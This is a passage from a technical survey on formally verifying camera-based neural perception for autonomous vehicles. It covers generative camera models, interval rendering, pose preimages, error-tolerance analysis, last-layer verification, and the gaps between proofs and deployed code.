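| GAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

A cell counts as unsafe if simulation finds at least one failure that starts there. Of the 1,825 undecided cells in the last row, 1,822 were still waiting for analysis.

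The complete result in the second row is for the less faithful generator. Akinwande and colleagues compared generated images with simulator images not used in training, using a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The greyscale GAN scored 0.449, reproducing the average brightness of the scene but losing its structure. The colour world model scored 0.823, compared with 0.489 for a colour GAN with about 130 times as many parameters.

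For the colour results, the researchers also replaced the benchmark's attention-based perception network with a convolutional one because it was easier to verify. In a separate test limited to 10 GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention-based network of the original size. But the convolutional network was less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for the attention-based one. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee links their generator to a real camera.

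### Rendering a known scene

If engineers have a 3D model of the place where a vehicle will operate, they can compute g with computer graphics instead of learning it. *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) does this for a whole region of camera positions at once. Its "interval image" gives each pixel a lower and upper limit for red, green and blue.

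The scene consists of coloured triangles. For each triangle, the method finds the pixels the triangle can cover and its possible distances from the camera when the camera is anywhere in the region. At each pixel, the method removes any triangle that is certainly behind another, then takes the range of the remaining triangles' colours. Habeeb and colleagues prove that the result contains every image the camera could take from the region.

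As in the sunbeam example, the interval image also contains images the camera could never take, because each pixel varies independently. If a white pole in front of a black wall always covers exactly one of two neighbouring pixels, the interval image still allows a wider pole or no pole.

A verifier finds every direction the network could choose for the interval image, and the program moves the region accordingly. If this leads to a possible collision, the program traces the colliding part of the region backwards and splits it to check whether the collision can really happen.

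Habeeb and colleagues tested the method on a road-following drone and a line-following warehouse robot, each with a 49 by 49 pixel camera. The method decided all 28 cases with routes of up to 10.5 metres, while an earlier exact method finished only 15. The largest scene took about 76 hours. After 20 hours, the method still had not decided five routes of 25.5 metres. The starting regions were tiny. In one scene, the drone was safe from every point of a small starting cube, but a cube 3 centimetres wide contained an unsafe starting point.

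The proof needs no measurement of image quality, because the 3D model defines the scene exactly. To apply the proof to a real place, an engineer has to assume that the model matches the place, that nothing moves except the vehicle, and that the camera always points in the same direction.

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the last assumption by allowing the camera to rotate. It also uses scenes made of coloured, partly transparent blobs called Gaussian splats, which software can reconstruct from photographs. Its method ran 2 to 14 times as fast as Habeeb and colleagues' on the same scenes and handled scenes with more than 750,000 blobs.

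However, its limits on the pixels can be very loose. Li and colleagues measured the average gap between each pixel's lower and upper colour limits, on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart. For small camera movements in a model of an airport, the gap was 0.64, but images sampled from the same movements varied by only 0.07. A verifier that used these limits would have to consider many images that the camera can't take.

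### From an image back to the camera's position

The preimage of a single image under the camera model g is the set of all situations that could have produced it. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, compute an over-approximation of this set to locate a camera relative to an object of known shape, such as a stop sign or runway markings.

The method divides the possible camera positions and angles into boxes. For each box, it computes in advance all the pixels the object could cover. When an image arrives, the program discards every box from which the camera could not have taken the image. It then narrows the remaining boxes by carrying constraints from the image back to the camera's position, using shared variables much as Koller and colleagues do.

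This avoids the specification problem for one object, because the sign's geometry replaces a list of pixel arrays. The guarantee requires an accurate description of the camera and the object, although both can include stated uncertainties. It also assumes that the number of wrong pixels stays below a chosen limit and that noise never removes pixels along the object's edges. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) gives a related method for building a position estimator with a certified error bound. That guarantee applies to uncluttered images that show the whole object, but real signs often stand among trees and other signs.

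### Which perception errors a vehicle can tolerate

Hsieh and colleagues start from the safety requirement and work backwards through the vehicle's motion and its controller. They stop at the output of the perception component, so they do not model images.

Suppose a vehicle must brake when an obstacle is less than 25 metres away, and its controller brakes when the estimated distance is below 30 metres. At a true distance of 22 metres, any estimate below 30 is acceptable, so the perception component can overestimate by almost 8 metres. At 60 metres, any estimate is safe. For each true state, the acceptable estimates are the preimage of the safe next states under the controller followed by the vehicle's motion. This set has few dimensions, even if the camera has millions of pixels.

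Hsieh and colleagues applied the idea to a vehicle that uses a network called LaneNet to estimate its distance from the lane centre and its heading relative to the lane:

1. Divide the vehicle's states into cells. In each cell, collect simulated images and fit a linear formula that predicts LaneNet's typical estimate, including any bias.
2. Use an optimiser to find a circle around the typical estimate in which every estimate is acceptable. Here "acceptable" means that the vehicle's tracking error, which combines its distance from the lane centre and its heading error, doesn't grow at the next step.
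3. Test LaneNet on at least 300 images per cell and count how often its estimate falls inside the circle.

If the measured share is p̂ and the number of test images is N, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share is at least

p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)).

For 300 images and δ = 0.1, the amount subtracted is 6.2 percentage points, so a measured share of 97% supports a true share of at least 90.8%. In the finest grid, which had 160 cells, several had measured shares above 90%.

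The share was lowest when the vehicle was almost perfectly centred, one of the safest positions. There, even a small perception error makes the tracking error grow, so the acceptable circle almost disappears. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the tracking error stay below a fixed limit, the share near the centre was no longer low. A low share can therefore mean that the requirement is too strict, rather than that the perception component is poor.

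The proof establishes that the vehicle is safe if every estimate is acceptable, but the tests measure only the share of estimates that are. If that share is 90%, the vehicle makes ten estimates per second and errors are independent, it has only a 4% chance of getting through three seconds without an unacceptable estimate. The share is therefore not the probability that the vehicle is safe. But an estimate outside the circle may do no harm, and errors in successive images are rarely independent. The measured share also depends on the test images, which covered three simulated road types, by day and at dawn.

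### Verifying only the last layers

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) keeps the real network but analyses only its final layers. It studies an Audi network that takes road images and outputs the next point and direction for a car to follow. One requirement was that the network should never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. "Far to the left" is a simple condition on the output, but nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as inequalities on the input image.

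To express it, they train a small additional network, called a characteriser, on images labelled by whether the road bends right. Its inputs are the values of neurons near the end of the driving network, rather than the image itself. The verifier searches for neuron values that make the characteriser output "right bend" and the driving network output "far left". In effect, it takes the preimage of "far left" through only the last few layers and checks whether that preimage overlaps the region for "right bend".

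The search needs limits on the neuron values, because if it allows every possible pixel array, it finds counterexamples that look nothing like a road. Cheng and colleagues use the ranges that occur in the training data, and sometimes also the ranges of the differences between neighbouring neurons. If a neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6 during training, the proof covers only that range, so a monitor in the car has to warn whenever the value falls outside it.

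Using training images from a stretch of German motorway, they proved that under these conditions the network never suggests steering far left on a right bend. They couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead there, and they suspect the network itself is the main reason. For some other properties, such as whether there was traffic in the next lane, the characteriser did little better than chance, probably because the last layers had discarded this information, which didn't affect the output.

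The proof also assumes that the characteriser recognises every right bend. If it doesn't, Cheng and colleagues offer a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the share of all images in which the characteriser misses a right bend. This guarantee also requires the network's output to be safe for all the training images. The probability can be high even when the characteriser misses many bends. If 5% of images show right bends and the characteriser misses one bend in five, γ is only 1%, so the guarantee is 99% even though the proof leaves out 20% of the bends.

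### Between the proof and the vehicle

A camera image usually passes through other software before it reaches the network. In Hsieh and colleagues' vehicle, this software crops the image, corrects lens distortion and resizes it. After LaneNet has marked the lane pixels, more code fits curves to them and converts the result to a view from above. A proof about LaneNet's weights alone would not cover errors in any of these steps. The compliance tests run the whole perception system, so they include these steps.

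For the taxiing aircraft, the generator produces images that are already cropped, grey and reduced in size. The proof therefore assumes that the aircraft's software prepares its images the same way as the software that prepared the training data. If an update changed the resizing method, the controller would receive different images, and the proof might no longer apply.

The program that runs on the vehicle can also differ from the mathematical formulas in the proof. One formula in the lane-keeping controller divides by the vehicle's speed, which would fail at zero. The C code instead uses a function that avoids the division. Hsieh and colleagues therefore used CBMC, a tool that verifies C programs, to check the controller's code together with the acceptable estimates and a model of the vehicle's motion. This check does not cover the code that runs LaneNet.

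Computers also round numbers. Suppose a computer rounds every result in the small network to three decimal places. For the input (0.4998, 0.1), the exact hidden values are 0.5998 and 0.3998, so A scores 0.9996 and B wins. Rounding changes the hidden values to 0.600 and 0.400, so A scores 1.000 and ties with B. Real computers keep many more digits, so rounding changes the answer only very close to a boundary. But errors can accumulate over the millions of operations in a large network, and they can differ between processors, which may add the same numbers in a different order. One safeguard is to prove that the right class wins by more than the largest possible rounding error. The verifier's calculations must also account for rounding.

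Finally, someone has to check that the vehicle is operating under the conditions the proof covers. Cheng and colleagues' monitor can detect some unfamiliar inputs, but an unfamiliar road could still produce neuron values within the usual ranges. A camera model with physical inputs makes part of this check easier. For example, a light sensor can detect when brightness leaves the range the proof covers, but no instrument can measure a GAN's latent variables.
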